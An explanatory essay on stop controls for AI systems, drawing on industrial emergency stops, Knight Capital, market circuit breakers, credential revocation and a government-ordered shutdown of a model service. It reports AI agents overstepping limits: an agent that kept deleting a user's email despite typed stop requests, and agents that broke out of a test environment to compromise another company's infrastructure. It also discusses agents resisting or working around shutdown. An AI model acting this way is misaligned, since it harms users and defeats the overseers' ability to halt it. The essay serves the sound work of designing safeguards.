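# Interrupting AI systems: stop controls as a safeguard against catastrophic errors and runaway behaviour

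## What it means to interrupt an AI system

Interrupting an AI system means pausing, redirecting or ending what it is doing. An authorised person or an automatic device can do this. A shutdown is an interruption that stops the system running, rather than pausing it or restricting what it may do. A stop control is the technical means of interruption, such as a button, a revoked password or a cable that can be unplugged. Journalists and legislators mostly say "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers, describes kill switches as tools that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. It gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where such tools are standard equipment.

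People can interrupt particular AI systems, but not AI in general. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS points out in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that many companies run many different services, and no single person controls them all. But an operator who controls the machines that one system depends on can shut that system down. What it means to interrupt a system therefore depends largely on what counts as part of it.

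### Model, weights, instance, agent

A trained model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called weights, that people can copy like any other file. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model and notes that they usually stay fixed after deployment. Its definition excludes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions an operator gives the model. Rewriting those instructions or switching off a computer does not change the weights.

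A model's weights do nothing until software runs them. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands of instances may run from the same weights. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), compare instances to separate running copies of a program on a computer. Each has its own history, memory and set of tools, so two instances of one model can serve different users and behave differently. New instances are easy to start. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, describes a hypothetical agent that launches seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they should count legally as one agent or seventeen. Stopping the work would mean halting all seventeen. Whoever makes a copy can also choose how much to carry over: the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. If the whole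 conversation is carried over, a new instance could continue the work from where a halted one stopped.

An agent is a model with tools and accounts that let it take actions over many steps. The model takes those actions indirectly, through separate software. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email: the model emits a request, and a separate program, which holds the email account, sends the message. Because that program is conventional software, conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever text the model produces. Below, "system" means the whole assembly, much as Chan and colleagues use the word in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) for a model together with the software that runs it.

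### What each interruption leaves running

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle its purchasing. The agent monitors stock levels, requests quotes from suppliers, places orders and pays invoices from a company account. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the program that calls the model runs on a cloud machine that the manufacturer rents. If the agent starts buying far too much steel, the staff have four options, none of which reverses the purchases already made.

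| What the staff do | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New steps; the agent's memory and half-finished plan stay in place for a restart | Orders already with suppliers, payments already with the bank, tasks that another program has on its schedule |
| Restrict it, for example by withdrawing its access to the bank account | Payments from that account | The agent, which can still order on credit, write to suppliers or try another way to pay |
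| Shut it down | This instance and its unfinished work | Everything already sent out; any other instances; the model, which goes on serving the developer's other customers |
| Delete it | The agent's program, instructions and memory, so that nobody can restart it from them | Everything already sent out; the weights on the developer's servers |

Deletion may be the least wise of these as an immediate response, even though it sounds the most thorough, because it can also destroy the record of what went wrong. The manufacturer also cannot delete the model's weights. The developer could, but that would end the model for every customer, and any copies made by others would survive.

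The entries in the right-hand column all include what Perez calls the blind spot of stop: messages already sent, orders placed, payments made and database entries changed. No interruption undoes these, wherever in the system it takes effect, so someone has to deal with them separately, for example by calling suppliers.

### Catastrophic errors and runaway behaviour

The steel purchase could have gone wrong in two ways. A catastrophic error is one wrong act with large effects, such as the agent reading kilograms as tonnes and placing a single order that the company cannot afford. Runaway behaviour is harm that continues or grows until something stops it. For example, the agent might fail to recognise the suppliers' confirmations, conclude that each order has failed, and order again every few minutes. Stopping the agent an hour later would do little about the single large order, except perhaps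 catch a payment still in progress, but it would prevent any further repeat orders.

Real cases will not always divide neatly into single errors and runaways. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. This is a runaway in form, since it is a long series of acts, but for a human it is over almost as quickly as a single mistake. In another of his scenarios, an office assistant slowly drifts beyond its task through steps that each look reasonable, and no single step would prompt anyone to stop it.

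### The emergency stop and the safe state

The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Scientific American that in a factory "it's one big switch", but for AI it is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (Peter Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026).

*Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires that a single human action trigger the stop at any time and in any operating mode. The stop must override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression. It must hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also requires a design in which the person pressing the button need not think about the consequences, so the designer must consider them beforehand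 and make sure that stopping creates no new hazard. Someone who halts the purchasing agent does have to think about consequences such as half-paid invoices.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation and ISO also require that an emergency stop back up other safeguards rather than replace them, and both exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. These rules are easy to forget in discussions of kill switches.

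Cutting the power immediately can be the wrong way to stop a machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold-rolling mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. Cutting the power suddenly leaves the sheet under tension, while a controlled stop lowers the tension gradually so that people can then handle the metal safely. Engineers therefore distinguish a stop that removes power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest before removing power.

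Abruptly halting a chemical reactor can cause the release that its operators fear, because the material inside may be hot, under pressure and halfway through a reaction. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system therefore shuts the process down in a fixed order. The goal is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm. This does not always mean switching everything off, since a plant that needs cooling would become more dangerous. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction, which has to keep working.

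Many industrial plants are designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Proposals for AI adapt this idea as a keep-alive signal, where the system halts unless somebody periodically renews its permission to run.

The Lac-Mégantic disaster shows that switching a machine off does not always make it safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, as Perez recounts, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. During the night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and moved its electrical breakers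 to off, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air leaked away, and the train, which had stood still for hours, rolled down into the town. The derailment and fire killed forty-seven people.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define the term. Perez's survey of such laws found few binding duties to stop a system and none that defines a safe state. For the purchasing agent, a sensible definition would probably require that every open order be confirmed or cancelled, that the records be intact, and that a named person be in charge of what remains. An engineer would recognise this as a shutdown sequence, which has to be written before anything goes wrong.

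### From the escalator to the agent

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, sorts stops into four kinds and gives a typical case of each. His scheme is useful because it shows which reassuring assumptions about the red button fail, and where they fail.

Nearly all of these conditions hold for an escalator. The hazard is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping normally makes riders safer. The remaining problems are that people fail to press the button or press it for fun, and that a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. For a time, Washington's transit authority did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

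Stopping a process plant can itself be dangerous, so the law gives the decision to trained operators. As a result, the worker who notices a danger may not be allowed to stop the plant. California tried to reduce this problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Any refinery employee there may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

On a railway, even a gentle stop puts an obstacle in front of the next train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the rear guard of a stopped train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and had to treat the silence afterwards as a danger signal too. Passengers lost some of their control over the brakes for similar reasons. On current trains, an alarm raised between stations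 only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out.

AI agents combine these difficulties. A stop may have to happen in a set order, as in a plant, and reach several parties, as on a railway. The developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the computers can each halt only part of the system, at layers ranging from the model to the power supply. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable agent could model the stop control and work around it, which no earlier machine could do. He grants that laboratory experiments show such resistance is possible, but not that it is common.

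The fourth kind does not cover every AI system. RTL Today cites Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, who considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. He says it becomes difficult once programs have permission to act on other software and machines. Most commercially useful agents have that permission, including the one buying steel.

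### Four views

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. People disagree about where the safeguard lies and how far anyone can rely on it.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, trusts controls outside the system, at least at the local level, where he told Hall that stopping a model can mean unplugging a cable. Nitzberg suggests another external control, a keep-alive signal built into every data-centre chip. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau, Stuart Armstrong and Stuart Russell have argued for designing the system itself to accept interruption and not learn to avoid it. Perez thinks the main question is who may order a stop and on what evidence. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School takes a similar view, insisting that companies settle their policies in advance. Nicolas Papernot,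 a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, gives a reason to think no switch is reliable once copies are out of reach. If an agent spread a self-replicating worm, he told AFP, defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device.

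## How a timely stop limits the damage

Most safeguards work only if somebody has predicted the fault. A filter that blocks payments to unknown suppliers does not prevent a purchasing agent from overpaying a known one, and engineers cannot repair a flaw until they have found it. Staff can use a stop control without knowing what went wrong. If they see the agent ordering far too much steel, they can halt it, whether the cause is a misread unit, a stolen password or something nobody has imagined. They can then look for the cause without further orders adding to the bill.

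In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had needed to know the source before acting, the agents might have had four more days to continue the intrusion.

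Perez argues that people should treat failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. If he is right, even a well-tested system needs a stop control, because testing finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A stop prevents only the harm still to come, so the sooner it happens, the more harm it can prevent.

### Noticing, deciding, carrying out

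Stopping time runs from the start of harmful behaviour to its end. Someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop, and the last step can be by far the shortest. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which would have stopped the escalator instantly at any point. A transit employee finally stopped it, and McCluskey died ten days later.

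Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm at first and the total doubles every hour, as it might with a program that keeps copying itself. After T hours the total is 2ᵀ units. A stop after 4 hours limits the harm to 2⁴ = 16 units, while a stop after 10 hours limits it to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Stopping six hours earlier therefore cuts the harm 64-fold. The benefit is much smaller if the harm grows by a fixed amount each hour, and it disappears if all the harm comes from one act.

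| How the harm grows (illustrative) | Total if stopped after 4 hours | Total if stopped after 10 hours | Share avoided by the earlier stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1 unit and doubles every hour | 16 | 1,024 | 98% |
| Adds 1 unit every hour | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| One irreversible act costing 1,000 units at the outset | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

Suppose the ten hours consist of six to notice, three to decide and one to carry out the stop. A switch that acts instantly would save one hour and halve the harm to 512 units. Halving the time to notice would save three hours and cut the harm to 128 units. An organisation with a slow alarm may therefore gain more from improving the alarm than from improving the switch.

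The doubling case also shows that a late stop can still be worthwhile, because half of the total harm arrives in the last hour. But the harm can't keep doubling for ever. A self-copying program eventually runs out of machines and a purchasing agent runs out of money, and stopping either one after that prevents little harm. Perez's review of 1,213 incidents of AI harm gives reason for caution about how quickly people stop real AI systems, since he found no stop at all in roughly eighty percent of them.

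### Pausing before an irreversible step

The useful safeguard against a single wrong order, such as the one in tonnes instead of kilograms, is a pause before the order goes out so that a person or a separate program can check it.

Pausing before every step would make the agent nearly useless, so its owner has to choose where to pause. Let p be the chance that a step is badly wrong, q the chance that the check catches the mistake, L the loss that the check would then prevent, and c the cost of the check. The pause pays for itself when p × q × L is greater than c. Suppose one order in 10,000 is badly wrong and a clerk catches half of those mistakes. If a bad steel order would lose the company $2 million, checking each steel order is worth $100, far more than a few minutes of the clerk's time costs. For orders on which the company could lose at most $200, the check is worth at most one cent.

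Reversibility matters so much because it changes L. If the company can cancel a mistaken order free of charge, L is little more than the trouble of cancelling it; otherwise, L is the full loss.

Guidance for AI agents follows much the same reasoning. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out the 2026 Singapore Consensus and its companion report on agents, cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by users. Bengio and colleagues also report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify "approval fatigue" as a weakness, because people who see too many requests begin approving them without looking. This is a reason to use checkpoints sparingly, since each needless pause lowers q, as used above,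 for the pauses that matter.

Human approval is also too slow for a system that takes thousands of small steps a second. Such a system needs an automatic pause, such as a spending limit that blocks further orders until somebody raises it. One American broker lost a large sum because it had no such limit.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them. The software, an automated order router rather than an AI agent, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges.

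A few days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag activated the old function on that server. Power Peg had originally used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders after requests were complete.

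The router generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, leading to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Its loss came from these positions, which stopping the router did not remove.

Knight missed warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 automated emails that referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had followed them up before trading began, Knight could have avoided the loss entirely.

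At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged under heavy trading. Staff therefore could not quickly tell what was happening or how serious it had become.

Knight's staff then tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This is probably the best evidence for stopping a system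 before diagnosing it, because trying to diagnose the router while it was running made the runaway worse.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If the positions built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. Disconnecting would also have cost the firm money, since the router normally handled about one percent or more of all trading in listed American shares, but a short interruption would probably have cost far less.

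A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode, as the SEC also pointed out, but Knight's history shows the limits of fixing faults one at a time. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly went on using test data in the live market. It changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly how to block erroneous orders from any source. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would not have depended on anyone knowing about either fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on market access.

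### Halting a whole market

Stock exchanges apply a similar safeguard to everyone at once. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when a share index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close, whatever the cause. The SEC approved the first American rules in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. It recounts their history in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent. South Korea's rules are similar, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). China's short-lived version, which the German broadcaster DW described at the time, was much tighter.

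| Market | Falls that cause a temporary halt | Length of halt | Fall that ends trading for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2012 | 7% and 13% | 15 minutes | 20% |
| South Korea | 8% and 15% | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7% |

A sensible trigger can go out of date, as the early American thresholds did. Regulators set them in index points, and the lower one, 250 points, was a 12% fall in 1988. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only about 4.5%. Regulators raised the lower threshold to 350 points, but by October 1997, when the breaker first halted trading, that was also a fall of only about 4.5%. The industry concluded that such a small fall did not justify a halt, and regulators switched to percentages.

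The current American circuit-breaker rules were first put to a real test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 index fell by 7% on each of four days within two weeks. The circuit breaker worked well as a way to stop trading. It promptly halted all of the more than 9,000 shares and similar securities, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some options continued to trade briefly, and about 5,000 of those trades were later voided.

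It is much less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The exchanges concluded that they did, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or just after the opening, which left no earlier trading for comparison, and prices normally swing less as the morning goes on, even without a halt. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no apparent harm.

Some economists doubt even that, mainly because a coming halt gives people a reason to sell faster. Investors who cannot trade during a halt are exposed to any news that arrives before it ends, so some sell early as the threshold approaches. Their selling pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a mathematical model and then looked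 for it in trading data. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains that they used S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings grew at an accelerating rate as the market neared a threshold. This fits their model, but prices also swing more in a steep fall when there is no breaker, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The most dramatic case was in China, where a circuit breaker came into force on Monday 4 January 2016 and ended trading early that day and again on Thursday. DW reported that when trading resumed after Thursday's 5% halt, it took one minute to reach the 7% threshold. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a magnet effect but said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump.

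The American evidence points the other way. On all four days in March 2020 the index fell further after the halt, and on 16 March it was down as much as 12.18%, but it never reached the 13% threshold. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that share returns stabilised afterwards. The WFE has an interest in a favourable finding, but a separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also reached a mostly favourable conclusion. It found larger price swings immediately after reopening, and more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The evidence on pauses in individual shares is less favourable. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that these pauses helped traders work out a price but caused extra volatility afterwards.

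Threshold design probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart in an already volatile market, so investors returning from the first halt could expect the second almost immediately. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly, rather than relying on price alone.

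His advice exposes a weakness in the argument that a stop can work without anyone knowing what went wrong. A trigger that ignores causes will also halt a system that is working properly. South Korea's stock exchange has a measure milder than a full trading halt, which stops computerised "program" trading for five minutes. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 uses of it on the main market by late September, against 26 in the whole of 2008. The mechanism by itself cannot easily distinguish a real danger to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade. On 6 November the exchange halted all trading on that market for the tenth time in the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Needless halts also do harm, which has to be weighed against the damage that useful halts prevent.

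Traders see a market halt coming and change their behaviour, whereas Knight's router could not anticipate being disconnected. A capable AI agent might behave more like the traders.

### Undoing as well as stopping

Bengio and colleagues' reasons for making agents interruptible include possible resistance to shutdown, irreversible actions, and errors that compound from one step to the next. Their definition of interruptibility covers reversing an agent's actions as well as pausing, redirecting or stopping them, and it requires mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with.

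They also favour graduated responses over a choice between leaving an agent alone and shutting it down. One of their examples is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which first slows the agent's tool use, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases uses a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Milder measures could also shorten the stopping time, because staff who are only half sure that something is wrong may be willing to slow an agent down long before they would shut it off.

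Requiring that an agent's actions be reversible goes further than most discussions of kill switches. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reverting its effects. They cite a framework in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that stopping an agent is insufficient without a way to reverse its impact, and call for mandatory undo and immediate rollback. They also cite Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group several actions so that an operator can reverse them together. For the purchasing agent, one group might include an order, the booking of a lorry to collect the steel and the scheduled payment, because cancelling only the order would leave the company paying for an empty lorry.

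The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes, so it is good evidence of agreement about what agents should allow. It is weaker evidence that undoing an agent's actions works, because support for that claim comes largely from frameworks and company recommendations rather than measurements of how often rollbacks succeed.

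An undo function can also reverse only what its owner controls or what other people agree to reverse. The manufacturer can restore its own database to yesterday's version, but it cannot make a supplier take back the steel. It could hold every order for an hour before sending it. A shutdown within that hour would cancel the order at no cost, as long as it also stopped the program that sends the held orders. The hold only helps if it is longer than the stopping time. If staff usually take four hours to notice a problem, an order held for one hour will already have been sent.

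## Stop controls outside the system, from one agent to a data centre

The manufacturer's staff could stop the purchasing agent at many points, from the program that runs it to the electricity supply of a data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues classify such stops by level, owner and action. The level is the layer of technology where the stop takes effect. The owner is whoever has technical control of that layer, who may be neither the system's developer nor its user. The action is what the owner does, which can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block a single address or cut the links between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

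For the purchasing agent, the scheme gives roughly these options.

| Level | Owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The manufacturer | End the session that is ordering steel | Stop the program and all its sessions |
| Credentials and accounts | The manufacturer, its bank, the model's developer | Revoke the agent's access to payments | Suspend the manufacturer's whole account |
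| Model service | The developer | Send one request to an earlier model | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Network | The manufacturer, the cloud company | Block traffic between the agent's machine and the bank | Disconnect the whole site |
| Chips | The data-centre operator or, under some proposals, a regulator | Disable one chip | Let the licences of all the chips lapse |
| Power | The data-centre operator, the electricity company | Switch off one rack of servers | Cut power to the building |

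None of these controls depends on the model's cooperation. The IT trade publication TechTarget recommends running a kill switch on separate management software, outside the model's reasoning and prompts. People can easily forget this principle when an agent has a chat window, because typing "stop" feels like pressing a stop button.

### Why typing "stop" is a request

An agent works in a loop. Its program sends the model the conversation so far, carries out the action the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. Someone can end the session by stopping this loop, after which the program no longer calls the model or carries out its requests. This can take less than a second, and the user loses only that session's unfinished work.

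A typed message normally leaves the loop running. The program adds the message to the conversation as more text for the model to respond to. The model may well respond by halting, but nothing forces it to.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own Mac mini. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Yue explained in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that this had worked on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting her email.

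Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Ending the processes was a stop control. Her messages had only been requests, and the safeguard she had set up beforehand was no stronger. It was a "guardrail prompt" telling the agent to check with her, according to Fortune (2026).

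The evidence for all this is Yue's own account, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists it as a reported incident. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* raised the possibility that none of it was real, partly because Yue never tried the single word "stop". That word would probably have worked, because OpenClaw compares each message with a fixed list of phrases and aborts the run if the message consists only of a listed phrase. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains that, by default, any other message sent during a run only guides it, starting from the model's next step. A long command that is already running can therefore go on deleting email before the model receives the message.

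OpenClaw (2026) soon extended the list in version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". That version also began to accept punctuation at the end, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" now counts. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the current FAQ lists all three commands she typed. The match still has to be exact, so "Stop deleting my email", which is not on the list, would presumably reach the model as ordinary text. But a looser rule would make the agent halt whenever a user asked it to stop a newsletter.

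Distinctive commands reduce this confusion. OpenClaw also has commands that begin with a slash. Its *Slash commands* specifies that the gateway, the software between the chat and the model, handles them when the message contains nothing else. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a similar design for a workplace assistant. Exact words that start with an exclamation mark run a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session, instead of starting a normal turn with the model. A button would be even simpler for someone in a panic, provided it is on the device they are using to supervise the agent.

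Ending the session may not stop everything, because an agent can start background processes that continue on their own. OpenClaw's users have to stop those separately. The FAQ's instructions are to ask the agent to end them, which is again a request. Anyone who wants certainty has to end them on the computer itself, as Yue did.

TechTarget describes a milder option, session quarantine, which keeps the session's work by suspending the problematic task or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. Staff can then correct the fault and resume, or restore the affected files and databases to an earlier state.

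### Credentials and accounts

A credential is a password, access token or cryptographic key that an agent's program presents when it asks another service to do something. An administrator revokes it by marking it as invalid with the service that issued it, which should then refuse the agent's requests. The manufacturer could revoke the agent's access to payments but leave its access to the stock records, so that staff could still ask it what it had ordered.

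The speed of revocation depends on how services check credentials. Some check every request against a central list, so the agent's first request after revocation fails. Others accept a token until the expiry time written into it. If a token is revoked an hour before it expires, the agent may keep its access for that hour. A company that needs fast revocation can issue tokens that last only a few minutes and renew them automatically.

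Revoking an agent's credentials leaves it running and able to use any that staff missed, so they need a complete list of the credentials each agent can use. Revocation also cuts off every other program that uses the same credential. If the agent shares a token with the payroll software, revoking it to stop the steel orders could also stop the wages. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this, and takes little work if the company does it from the start.

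Companies already sell such controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce business MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Salesforce is describing a product it sells.

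TechTarget's hard stop combines several of these measures by ending the agent's network connections and the program itself, and revoking the keys of the agent and any associated agents. A person can start it from a dashboard, or a circuit breaker can halt the agent when it passes a limit on spending or on the number of requests. TechTarget advises that the command take effect in fractions of a second, so it prefers sending the stop message straight to the agent's software over having the software check for one at intervals. If the software checked every 30 seconds, the agent could run for up to 30 seconds after somebody pressed the button.

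The developer can cut the agent off from the model by suspending the manufacturer's account, which requires no access to the manufacturer's computers. The agent's program then receives an error message instead of its next instruction. A well-written program halts and alerts somebody, but a poorly written one may keep retrying for hours or finish a script it has already started. The suspension also ends everything else the manufacturer does with the model through that account, such as running an assistant that answers customers' questions.

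### Switching off the service

A developer can also withdraw a model from all users at once, and a bill before the US Congress would require developers to maintain this ability. Each request to a hosted model includes the model's name. The developer changes the software that receives requests so that it returns an error for that name. Customers don't have to do anything, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can reverse the change later.

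Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 12 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to both after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the workaround was. The shutdown was a response to possible misuse rather than runaway behaviour, but shutting down a runaway model would work in much the same way.

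Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order covered only foreign nationals, both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the result a global kill switch. A developer that wants to be able to stop only one industry, country or type of use has to record that information about its users before the emergency.

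Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 p.m. and wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Cutting off his account therefore took about a minute at most. Anthropic must have spent the rest of the time working out what the order required, deciding to comply by cutting off everyone, and preparing the change. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

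Anthropic could not complete the shutdown alone, because cloud companies also sold access to its models. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic had asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic restored its own service the next day and had to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry separately. A plan for shutting down a service therefore needs a list of resellers as well as a way to switch off the company's own service.

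Shutting down a service causes wide disruption. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) points out that customers worldwide lost access for 18 days, many while they were putting the models to use. One customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss was eroding its viability. The think tank CEPA adds that the shutdown came without warning or a transition period and hurt cyber defenders, who were among those the order was supposed to protect.

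Rasser proposes a range of smaller measures. A narrow way round the safeguards might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while a moderate risk of misuse might call for tighter limits on access and more detailed logs. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Bengio and colleagues recommend similar graduated responses for single agents, whereas Rasser's apply to a whole service.

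### Falling back to an earlier model

Withdrawing a model does less damage if another can take over some of its work. Anthropic left its other models running in June, and the error message that Willison received included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model. Customers had to make that change themselves. A developer could instead redirect requests automatically, which would be quicker but might surprise customers whose software behaves differently with the older model.

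The narrowest version of this control blocks single requests. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects potentially harmful requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users therefore lose some of the new model's help, but far less than they lost in June.

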